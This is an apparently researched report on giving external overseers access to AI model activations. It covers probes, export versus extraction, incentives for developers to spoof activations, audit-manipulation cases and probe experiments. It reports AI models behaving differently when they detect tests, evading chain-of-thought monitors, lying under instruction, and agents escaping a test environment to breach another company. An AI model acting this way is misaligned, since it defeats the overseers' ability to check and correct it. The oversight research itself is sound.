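# Cooperative and non-cooperative access to AI model internals for external oversight

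## Activations, and two ways for an outsider to obtain them

External oversight of AI means that people outside the developer, the company that trains or runs a model, check the model. These overseers may be evaluators, regulators or, under some future treaty, inspectors. Most overseers so far have worked from a model's outputs, sending it questions and studying the answers. A newer kind of check uses the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.

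An overseer can obtain activations in two ways. In export, or cooperative access, the developer's own software records the activations and sends them to the overseer. In extraction, or non-cooperative access, the overseer obtains them without having to trust that software, for instance by attaching its own device to the machine. Export is easier to arrange, but the overseer has to trust the developer that the activations are real. Extraction would remove the need for that trust, but it is much harder to build.

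### What activations are and how a probe reads them

A language model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training. They are the same for every user and determine how the model turns an input into an output. The activations are the intermediate results of that computation, so they change with every input. Anyone who has both the weights and the input can recompute the activations to within small rounding differences.

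Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it. This produces one activation vector per token per layer, so a prompt of 500 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 40,000 vectors. The model uses the last token's vector from the final layer to compute its logits, which are raw scores for every possible next token, and picks the next token based on those scores.

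A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from these vectors, such as whether the model is lying or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind made probes of the second sort. They ran prompts with known labels through the model and kept the activation vectors from one layer near the middle. The simplest probe, a linear one, consists of a vector w of the same length as the activation vectors. To score a prompt of n tokens, the probe multiplies each activation vector x by w, entry by entry, adds up the products and averages over the tokens:

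score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

Training adjusts w and a constant b so that the score plus b, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, is high for the harmful prompts and low for the harmless ones. The trained probe raises an alarm when that number exceeds a chosen threshold.

Probes need little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes did about as well as a separate language model reading the same prompts, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. But probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where averaging across tokens dilutes the signal. For example, if ten tokens out of 10,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.005. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of the average fixed much of this problem. None of the team's methods helped much against attackers who adapt to the probe.

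Developers already use such tools on their own models, so their software already reads the activations an overseer would want. Google has put probes into the Gemini models that the public uses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect activations at every token the model produces and pass suspicious cases to heavier automated investigators, with the whole monitoring system using roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

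### How large a record of activations is

Storing the activations is a separate issue, as an example shows. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's documentation for a family of models with public weights, lists 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 values for the version with 70 billion parameters. This example assumes 2 bytes per value, a common format for running such models.

| Record | Calculation | Size |
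|---|---|---|
| One token, one layer | 8,192 × 2 bytes | about 16 KB |
| One token, all layers | 16,384 bytes × 80 | about 1.3 MB |
| One million tokens, all layers | 1,310,720 bytes × 1,000,000 | about 1.3 TB |

Meta measured its tokenizer at 3.94 characters of English per token, so the record takes up more than 300,000 times the space of the corresponding text. After some 107,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the record is larger than the model's weights, which take up 140 GB in the same format. The largest model in the family, with 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 values, would produce 4.1 MB per token. These figures count only the vector that leaves each layer. Each layer of the 70-billion-parameter model also computes an intermediate vector of 28,672 values, which an overseer might want too.

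Researchers have stored records on this scale. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, saved activations from Google's open Gemma 2 models to train interpretability tools. Activations from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, over 8 billion tokens at 4 bytes per value, filled about 100 TiB. That is about 14 KB per token, close to the Llama figure. The whole project saved about 20 PiB, or roughly 22,000 TB. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that the successor project stored about 110 petabytes of data.

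For oversight, the record can be much smaller. A probe that reads one layer needs 16 GB per million tokens instead of 1.3 TB, and if the probe runs next to the model, only its scores have to be sent to the overseer. A developer could also send a fingerprint, a short summary that the overseer checks by running the model again. But if the developer's software reduces the data, the overseer has to put more trust in that software because it receives less data.

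### Why outputs alone have become weaker evidence

Testing a model by its outputs works as long as the model behaves the same way in the test as it does in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives this as its main reason for letting outsiders see activations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, wrote it with the auditing institute AVERI.

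The best evidence there that awareness of being tested changes behaviour comes from an experiment that Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. When they removed passages where the model reasoned about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

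Mentions of this kind have become common. *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post, reports a rate of 10 to 15% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% in earlier models. The post also says that Apollo Research saw so many of these mentions in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. OpenAI also accepts that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests.

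An overseer who can read the chain of thought can discount runs in which the model mentions a test, but not runs in which it recognizes one silently. Anthropic used probes and a tool that turns activations into text to study its Mythos Preview model, and found unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. A later Anthropic tool gave a figure of 16%. The methods differ, so neither estimate of unspoken awareness is firm, but both are well above what an overseer would estimate from the text alone. The text may also be getting less reliable. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledged that this model has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and can sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

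A controlled study supports the idea that activations keep a signal that no longer appears in the text. *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied models trained to write type hints, a feature of Python code, more often in test-like settings. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The difference in behaviour persisted, at 7.0 percentage points in the main model and 65.3 in a smaller one. Linear probes trained on other kinds of task still distinguished test from deployment, with an AUROC of 0.81 for the main model and 0.71 for the smaller one. (AUROC scores a detector from 0.5, which is chance, to 1.0, which is perfect separation.) The signal is real, but an AUROC of 0.71 is too weak to base a verdict on, and the researchers had deliberately trained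 the models to behave differently in test-like settings.

Apollo Research goes further and claims that training suppresses activations less easily than outputs. It offers no experiment to support this, and the claim is the weakest part of its case. Its stronger argument is that outsiders with ordinary access can't check a developer's findings. Anthropic could measure silent awareness in Mythos Preview because it had the activations, while such an outsider could only read the result. Apollo Research therefore asks that outside evaluators get whatever access the developer's own evaluators had. That includes steering, which means altering activations while the model runs, for example to weaken the internal signal of being in a test. Steering requires the developer's cooperation, because an overseer who has only a record of activations, whether exported or extracted, can inspect them but not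 alter them.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Auditors use three terms from software testing to describe how much of a model they can see. Later work draws on the definitions in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses black-box access to mean sending queries and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the inside, such as logits or samples of internal logs, without the full weights. White-box access means full visibility into weights, architecture, training data and all internal components. The paper then uses these terms to define four levels of assurance, each including the access of the level below.

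| Level | Access to the model | What the auditor still assumes | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Black-box, with chain of thought and logits | The company's statements are largely true | Achievable now |
| 2, moderate | Grey-box | The sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | White-box | The monitoring works as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
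| 4, very high | As level 3, plus tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | Well-studied cryptography holds and nobody has a completely novel way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Papers differ on whether grey-box access includes activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the ability to observe some activations as grey-box access and reserve white-box for full access, which includes the ability to change activations. Casper and colleagues also allow activations under grey-box. Under the definitions in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an evaluator could have grey-box access without seeing any activations, which the paper's list of access types puts under a separate entry for model internals. The paper's placement of logits also varies, since the glossary gives them as an example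 of grey-box access while the first level of assurance includes them. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, avoid the problem with a numbered scale that runs from the output to the logits and then inward, one layer at a time. An agreement for "grey-box access" may not give an overseer any activations, so it is safer to name the layers.

Companies resist the deeper levels of access. Goyal and colleagues give trade secrets and privacy as the reasons. Charnock and colleagues add that activations and gradients can help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model, in some cases even weights. They suggest that evaluators work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or that they work on the developer's premises. Either arrangement may well protect the secrets, but every number an evaluator receives through the interface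 has passed through the developer's software.

The table shows that depth of access cannot settle this, because an auditor at the third level already has white-box access. The fourth level mostly adds a reason to believe that the access is genuine. Brundage and colleagues expect that level to matter for agreements between rival states, where each side must assume that the other will cheat if it can.

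### Permission and honesty are separate questions

The term "non-cooperative" is misleading because a developer can consent to non-cooperative access. Whether the developer permits a reading is separate from whether the reading depends on the developer's honesty. For example, a developer can sign a contract that lets an inspector attach a device to its servers, which is extraction with the developer's full consent. If a court instead orders an unwilling developer to hand over activations, the access is still export because the developer's software writes the file, and the order does not ensure that the numbers in it are true.

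Several arrangements fall between a file that the developer sends and a device that the overseer owns.

**The overseer's code inside the developer's software.** Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a system but cannot copy its parameters. The overseer picks the layers and writes the probe, and the developer might not learn what the probe looks for. Although the developer has consented, the overseer still depends on its honesty, because the code analyzes whatever vectors the developer's software supplies. The overseer depends on the developer in the same way when the developer exports activations for analysis elsewhere.

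**A chip that attests to the exporting code.** In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about its identity, its configuration and the state it is running in. If the overseer has reviewed the exporting program and the chip confirms that exactly this program is running, the overseer no longer has to take the developer's word for it. The overseer must instead trust the chip's maker and the quality of the review. Attestation of the program does not show that it received the right model or a real user's input, or that other machines run the same program. Whether this case is closer to export or extraction depends on how much of the chain the signature covers. Brundage and colleagues report one early trial, in which the nonprofit OpenMined tested mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, so far only with small systems outside production.

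Developers spread large models over many chips, and an inspector can record the activations that travel between them by attaching a device to the cables. The model needs this traffic in order to work, so the overseer does not rely on a report prepared for an inspection. This is extraction, but it is not fully independent of the developer, who normally has to let the inspector in. The device also records only what crosses that link, and raw traffic carries no labels. If the overseer learns from the developer which bytes belong to which layer, the overseer is partly relying on the developer's honesty again.

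After an incident, investigators might take a memory image, which is a copy of everything in a machine's memory at one moment. They might do this with the developer's help or under a warrant, so the developer may or may not have given permission. Whether they must rely on the developer's honesty depends on who makes the copy and with what tools. If the developer's engineers make it and send it over, it is an export in an unusual format. A running model keeps overwriting its activations, so an image taken an hour later may hold no trace of the computation in question.

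### The developer and the model as adversaries

The developer is one of two adversaries an overseer may face, since it has a product to sell and perhaps a law to comply with. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier research in which an audited party strategically manipulates an audit, and conclude that auditors should test whether the evidence is faithful. The manipulation specific to activations is activation spoofing, which means reporting activations that did not come from the claimed model processing the claimed input. An honest developer can also export the wrong activations if an engineer records the wrong layer or an old version of the model, and the overseer cannot easily distinguish such a mistake from spoofing.

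The other adversary is the model. It may behave well because it recognises a test, and it may develop internal states, through training or otherwise, that a probe misreads. Choosing between export and extraction does little to address these problems, so the comparison mostly concerns the developer. If the developer is honest, both routes deliver the same vectors, and a probe that misreads the exported vectors will also misread the extracted ones.

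The two problems overlap when a model can interfere with the machines around it. Goyal and colleagues report that autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now monitors for attempts to defeat safeguards. If a model could tamper with the software that exports activations, an overseer would have reason to distrust the export even if the developer acted in good faith.

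## Formal arguments about when a developer would falsify what it exports

An overseer that relies on exported data depends on the developer's honesty, and a developer sometimes has a reason to lie. If a probe run on the genuine activations would show that a new model deceives its users, the overseer may demand more work before release, and the developer could lose sales and its lead over competitors during the delay. The developer could avoid the delay by falsifying the export instead of fixing the model. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulation and bad publicity act on a company from outside, so the company only has to appear to comply.

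A developer can also hide an unwelcome finding from the overseer by refusing to export anything. Refusing is simpler than lying, but it makes the overseer wonder why.

### Why a refusal is hard to interpret

The usual reasons for refusing access are trade secrets and user privacy, which are unrelated to deceit. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds security as a reason, listing threats that range from an evaluator who stores login details carelessly to a government that breaks into the evaluator's systems and steals the model's weights. An honest developer would worry about these threats as much as a dishonest one.

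If disclosure itself had no drawbacks, refusing to disclose would be strong evidence of a bad result. Suppose each developer knows how its model would score in an inspection, from 0 to 100. A developer whose model would score 90 discloses, because otherwise the overseer would group it with lower-scoring ones. The best of those still silent then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down the scale until only the worst are left. Economists call this unraveling, and it would let the overseer treat silence as a score of zero.

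Private costs break the chain. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, model a company that knows its own value x and its own cost of disclosure c, while outsiders know neither. Outsiders assign silent companies a value P, and a company discloses only if x − c is at least P. In equilibrium the outsiders are right on average:

P = the average of x among companies with x < P + c

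In the example, suppose the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Half the developers lose nothing by disclosing, and the other half would lose secrets worth 40 points. P is then about 28. Developers with nothing to lose stay silent if they score below 28, and those with secrets stay silent if they score below about 68. Roughly one silent developer in five has a score above 50, and the overseer can't tell which ones.

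Partial access is just as ambiguous. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, three researchers conducted the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A company would set limits like these whether it was protecting its secrets or had something to hide.

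Bertomeu and colleagues find that companies disclose more when disclosure costs less. This suggests that an overseer could help by offering to work on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. The developer then loses most of its innocent reasons to refuse, and a refusal becomes more suspicious. But Bertomeu and colleagues assume that whatever a company discloses is true, which an overseer cannot assume about exported activations.

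### When falsifying pays

Game theorists have studied this kind of lying since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. In an inspection game, one party has promised to follow a rule and may gain by secretly breaking it, while an inspector with limited resources tries to deter or catch it. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition. Let G be what the developer gains if the overseer misses the falsification, F the penalty if the overseer catches it, and d the chance of detection. Honesty is worth zero. Falsifying is worth, on average,

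(1 − d) × G − d × F

This is positive, so that falsifying pays, as long as d is below G/(G + F).

Suppose avoiding a delay is worth $0.5 billion to the developer, and the penalty for being caught is $1.5 billion, including fines under a law such as the EU's AI Act and lost business. The threshold for the chance of detection is then 0.5/2.0, or 25%. At a 20% chance, the developer still gains $0.1 billion on average by falsifying, and at 30% it loses $0.1 billion. Both amounts are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to them. If the delay would cost $5 billion, the overseer would need a detection rate of 77%.

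A 25% detection rate deters only a developer that does this calculation and gets the same numbers. A developer that falsifies anyway succeeds three times out of four. An overseer who meets the threshold therefore has a reason to expect honesty, but little evidence that any particular export is genuine.

The formula also assumes that a developer loses its gain if it is caught. If the overseer finds the falsification a year after release, the developer may already have earned the money. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) uses a version in which the offender keeps the gain. The threshold is then G/F, which is 33% in the example, and if G is larger than F, no amount of checking deters the offender. Timing also matters in *Agreements Have a Clock*, where Gan (2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. Detecting a violation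 is useful only while the other country can still respond. Growing computing power shortens that window, and in the main example the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months.

False alarms raise the threshold further because they make honesty less attractive. If an honest developer faces a chance α of a false accusation that costs it f, Avenhaus's condition becomes d > (G + αf)/(G + F). With a 10% chance and a cost of $0.4 billion, the threshold in the example rises from 25% to 27%. The increase is small, but honest mistakes in recording activations could realistically cause false alarms.

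Checks cost the overseer money and find nothing if every developer is honest, so the overseer is tempted to cut them, which makes falsifying worthwhile again. In the textbook equilibrium, both sides randomize, and developers falsify at the rate k/r, where k is the cost of a check and r is the value to the overseer of catching a falsification. This rate doesn't depend on the penalty. Raising the penalty only lets the overseer check less often, a result that game theorists call the paradox of penalties.

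There are reasons not to take the paradox too literally. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to them more than the theory predicts. The paradox also depends on what the inspector cares about. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) models an inspector that collects the fines and bears the losses from violations it misses, and in that model a higher fine does reduce violations. Avenhaus's more direct solution is for the inspector to commit credibly to its inspections in advance. For AI oversight, a law or contract that fixes the rate of checks would probably deter falsification better than a larger fine with checks left to the overseer's discretion.

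### How many checks reach the threshold

An overseer who cannot verify every record can verify a random sample. If a share p of the records is false and the overseer checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway device that records a data centre's traffic. In one example, if 0.1% of the records are falsified, an overseer who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of detecting it. This probability doesn't depend on the total number of records, so larger systems don't need more checks.

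Deterrence in the example takes far fewer checks, since 288 give a 25% chance of finding falsification at the same 0.1% rate. This assumes the overseer recognises every false record it draws. If it recognises only half of them, the share of records it can identify as false falls to 0.05%, and it needs 576 checks for the same chance. The table shows the results under different assumptions about gains and penalties. In the row on weak enforcement, regulators impose the penalty in only half of the cases they detect, which cuts the expected penalty to $0.75 billion.

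| Case (0.1% of records false) | Detection needed | Checks if the overseer recognises every false record | Checks if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|---|
| G = $0.5 billion, F = $1.5 billion | 25% | 288 | 576 |
| False alarms, as above | 27% | 315 | 630 |
| Developer keeps the gain | 33% | 406 | 811 |
| Weak enforcement | 40% | 511 | 1,022 |
| G = $5 billion | 77% | 1,466 | 2,932 |

Even the largest of these numbers looks affordable, so the argument depends mostly on whether its other assumptions hold.

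The first is random sampling, where the overseer picks the records and the developer can't predict which. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows that an audited company that controls the sample can assemble one that looks representative and passes a fairness test that the full data would fail. Predictable checks have a similar weakness. Avenhaus reports that fines from ticket inspections on Munich's public transport covered only about half of what the inspectors cost, although the theory predicts that they should break even. He suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets.

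The figure of 576 also assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that each false record has its own 50% chance of getting past the overseer. If the overseer's test always catches one kind of falsification and never catches another, a developer that knows this will use the second kind, and no number of checks will catch it.

The most doubtful assumption concerns p, because the developer chooses how much to falsify. If only ten records in a billion reveal the problem and the developer alters just those ten, the overseer would need about 29 million checks to reach 25%. Sampling works well when the developer has to change many records to hide a finding, such as a high average rate of deception, but badly when the finding rests on a few incriminating records.

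A provider may need to change very few answers to shift even an average. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, study audits of whether a yes-or-no classifier treats two groups equally. If 400 test cases are split evenly between the groups, a provider that exceeds the allowed gap by one percentage point needs to change only two answers to pass. They assume that the auditor has planted canaries, which are cases whose true answers the auditor knows. Their detection formula is the sampling formula with p multiplied by q, where q is the chance that the provider fails to spot a canary. With five canaries and q at 0.8, the auditor catches the two changes about 2% of the time, far below the 25% needed in the example.

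### The bouncer problem

So far the overseer has had some way to tell a false record from a true one. In *The Bouncer Problem* (2019; published in a journal in 2020 as *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*), Le Merrer and Trédan ask what happens when the overseer has only the other party's word. Their example is a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but gives each of them another reason, such as their white shoes. Someone given that reason can check only that they have white shoes and were turned away, both of which are true.

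In the formal version, a company's classifier makes yes-or-no decisions about customers using features that the law forbids, such as age or sex. When a customer asks for an explanation, the company finds a second classifier that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer for this customer, and explains that one instead. Such a classifier always exists because it has to match the real one on only one case. Half of all possible classifiers that use only permitted features give the matching answer. A single explanation therefore can't prove that the company didn't discriminate.

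Several queries can expose the lie. If the bouncer then admits someone else in white shoes, the shoes were not the real reason. Le Merrer and Trédan call two cases an incoherent pair if they match on every permitted feature but receive different decisions. They prove that every classifier relying on forbidden features produces at least one such pair, and that an honest one produces none. The proof guarantees only that someone who tries every possible input will find a pair, and trying every input is not feasible for modern models.

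To see how hard the search is in practice, they trained 30 small neural networks on a dataset of 1,000 German bank customers. Replacing a customer's employment, sex and marital status, age and foreigner status with another customer's changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. Changing only sex and marital status did so in 0.27%. They calculate that a tester who wants 99% confidence needs 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second. (The sampling formula gives somewhat lower figures for these average rates, 107 and 1,704.)

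Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that this undermines remote explanations in general. Their impossibility result for one explanation is sound, but their conclusion about several queries is too pessimistic for regulators, because a regulator could submit 2,555 applications and a bank customer can't. Two of their other points do apply to regulators. A company can limit the number of queries or block whoever sends too many, and although finding a pair proves that the company lied, it may have lied even if no pair is found.

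Their proof is about explanations of decisions, so applying it to activations is an analogy. The analogy is close when the overseer doesn't have the weights, because it sees only an input, an output and the vectors that the model supposedly computed between them, and has nothing to compare the vectors with. An overseer that can run the model again is much better off because it can recompute the vectors. But it still has to know that the weights are those of the model in use and that the input is what the user sent. If the developer supplies both, recomputing the vectors shows only that they are consistent with what the developer supplied.

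### Fairwashing and the need for an outside anchor

Later research treats the bouncer's trick as a form of fairwashing, which means manipulating an audit so that a system looks fair without changing how it treats its users. The company may give false explanations, as the bouncer does, or answer the auditor differently from everyone else.

Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report of a similar case in practice, in which Japanese regulators searched Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, ran the same searches and deleted the scam advertisements it found, so the regulators saw fewer scams than Japanese users did. Meta could do this without forging any records because it knew where the regulators would look.

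One reply to the bouncer problem is to give the auditor independent knowledge of the correct answers, such as its own set of labelled cases. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer, Trédan and colleagues prove that this knowledge is useless if the company has it too, because the company can then choose answers that look both fair and plausible. Even when the knowledge was private, companies in their experiments on photographs and census data could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 cases to 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap in only one of four set-ups. In the other three the task was harder, so honest models made more errors and the manipulated answers were harder to spot.

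Godinot and colleagues instead hide which questions the auditor is asking. The provider answers a large set of cases and commits to the answers by sending a digest, a short code that would no longer match if any answer changed. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to retrieve some of the answers without revealing which. The provider can no longer alter just the two answers that matter, and has to change many across the whole set. In tests on three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, although the chance stayed very low in the dataset where one group made up only 8% of the cases. The improvement is an estimate, not a guarantee, because the underlying theorem gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider to pass, and fewer might also be enough.

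The order of events in this protocol would also suit exported activations. The developer should commit to all its records before it learns which ones the overseer will check. Otherwise it can prepare those records carefully and falsify the rest. But a commitment only proves that the developer hasn't changed a record since committing to it, not that the record was accurate in the first place.

An export therefore needs to be checked against some fact about the computation that the developer doesn't control. One such fact would be a separate record of what entered and left the data centre, which Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to provide. Another would be the model's confirmed identity. Tlaie and Farrell propose checking a digital signature or hash (a code similar to the digest) before an evaluation, so that nobody can substitute a better-behaved model. This works only if someone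 other than the developer has established that the hash belongs to the model the public uses. Secret test cases also help, but given the results of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, they are a weak check on their own.

The overseer who holds the anchor must be honest too. Earlier work on manipulated audits assumes a trustworthy auditor, according to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), which studies a company that acts through a colluding auditor. A developer that can't falsify the anchor could still try to get the overseer who holds it to collude, which is a reason for more than one overseer to keep a copy.

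## Experiments on what access to activations adds to an audit

Guarding against falsified activations is worthwhile only if activations improve an audit. Several experiments have tested whether they do by comparing auditors who can see a model's activations with auditors who see only its outputs. Nearly all of these experiments use genuine activations, so they show what an overseer would gain from an unfalsified export or a successful extraction.

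The most systematic comparison comes from Goyal and colleagues, who point out that auditors need data and computing power as well as access. They varied all three together to test whether more data could make up for missing access. If it could, an auditor whom a company denies access to a model's internals could ask for more queries instead.

### How the comparison works

The auditor in these experiments is a small neural network used as a probe. The experiments measure access on Goyal and colleagues' numbered scale, which runs from the output to the raw score or probabilities and then inward through the hidden layers. They measure data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe.

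Goyal and colleagues trained a probe 64 times for each combination, with different random starting points and draws of data. When they added a level of access, they froze what the probe had already learned and trained only the new part, so that any improvement would come from the new information. The scores are a minimum, since a better auditing method might get more from the same access.

Activations added little when the probe had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With probes of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access rarely reduced it by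 more than 0.03. The gap is calculated from outputs alone, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An overseer who only wants to check for this kind of discrimination has little reason to ask for activations.

### Catching a response to a different input

Activations mattered more when the developer was dishonest. In the second task, the developer receives a query, runs the model on a different input and passes off the result as the response to the query. For example, an auditor might ask about one loan applicant, and the bank might return the model's response for a similar applicant who got the opposite decision. The score and activations that the bank reports are genuine, but they belong to the other applicant. This is a simple case of activation spoofing, and Goyal and colleagues treat it as a form of fairwashing.

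The experiment used 1,500 trained classifiers. Each takes five numbers as input, passes them through hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 values, and gives a yes-or-no answer. The probe was trained on labelled honest and manipulated responses from about 1,050 of these classifiers, then tested on single responses from about 240 others.

| What the probe sees | Average gain in AUROC | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| The yes-or-no answer | – | 0.50 |
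| Also the raw score | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Also the last hidden layer (8 values) | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Also the middle hidden layer (16 values) | almost none | 0.64 |
| Also the first hidden layer (32 values) | 0.05 | 0.69 |

With only the answer, the probe did no better than chance, since "yes" could be the right answer for either applicant. With full access, it rated a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one 69% of the time on average, which is still modest.

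The average, though, includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which stayed near chance at every level of access. If those probes scored 0.50, the other four data settings averaged about 0.74 at full access. Scores rose little after about 100 queries per classifier, and a larger probe rarely helped beyond the smallest sizes. The best configurations therefore combine every hidden layer with at least 100 queries per classifier, but Goyal and colleagues show their scores only as contour plots and don't state the values.

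Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input helps because it still carries information about the input that later layers have lost. A classifier's later layers keep mainly what the decision requires. Two applicants of different ages and incomes may produce almost the same activations in the last layer if the model assigns them the same risk. The 32 values in the first layer still reflect the five input numbers, so they can conflict with the query that the auditor sent. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the middle layer should then have helped a little too. An overseer who holds the weights could run the model again instead of using such a probe.

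These results may not carry over to language models. The classifiers have 56 hidden values, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama model produces more than 650,000 for every token. A real auditor also won't have a thousand similar models with labelled examples of cheating to learn from. And the experiment covers only one kind of substitution, and the details matter a lot. When the researchers chose the substitute input more crudely, the raw score alone gave near-perfect detection, so the hidden layers could add almost nothing.

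Nobody in the experiment faked any activations, which is its biggest gap for comparing export and extraction. Goyal and colleagues expect faking many layers to be harder than flipping an answer. They say an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to notice such a fake, but they didn't test whether an auditor could notice one.

### Catching lies in language models

The third task used real language models: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and false replies by language models. In each, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city. The model has hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows an instruction to deceive and wrongly judges a statement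 that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply, but not the instruction.

The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

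In this experiment, a probe given 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.92, slightly above the 0.90 of a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts, the other five layers together added only about 0.01. An overseer looking for lies of this kind could therefore request only the layer nearest the output.

The experiment also needed little processing time or storage. Computing the activations for all of the about 20,800 transcripts took 2.4 hours of GPU time, and storing them took about 70 GB. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the neural probes.

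The benefit of access varied between models. With small probes and 3,000 transcripts, full access raised the score from 0.78 with the reply text alone to 0.99 for Mistral, and from 0.91 to 0.99 for Gemma. A regulator that based its access rules on results from Gemma would underestimate how much access auditors need for Mistral.

These probes may not detect lying at all. The model's input includes an instruction to deceive, which affects the activations even though the probe isn't given the instruction itself. A probe could therefore score well by picking up traces of the instruction. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their tests on other kinds of lies make it look likely.

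### Lies that the probe did not train on

Goyal and colleagues applied the probes from the last experiment, without retraining, to three other kinds of lies in Liars' Bench. In two of them, a user who states harmful intentions asks about a hazardous topic, and the model either picks a wrong answer or denies knowing the right one. In the third, the model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally says it is. The table shows the AUROC with full access and 3,000 transcripts, averaged over probe sizes. Blank cells are combinations that the dataset lacks.

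| Kind of lie | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.74 | |
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.87 | |
| The same, counting only replies that deny knowledge | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 | |
| Describes itself falsely | 0.81 | | | 0.79 |

The average is 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the lies the probes were trained on. Even some of the better scores are doubtful. Every lie in the second row is a denial, while most honest replies are not, so a probe can do well there by distinguishing "no" from "yes". When all the replies are denials, Qwen's score falls from 0.87 to 0.62, although that test has only 47 honest replies.

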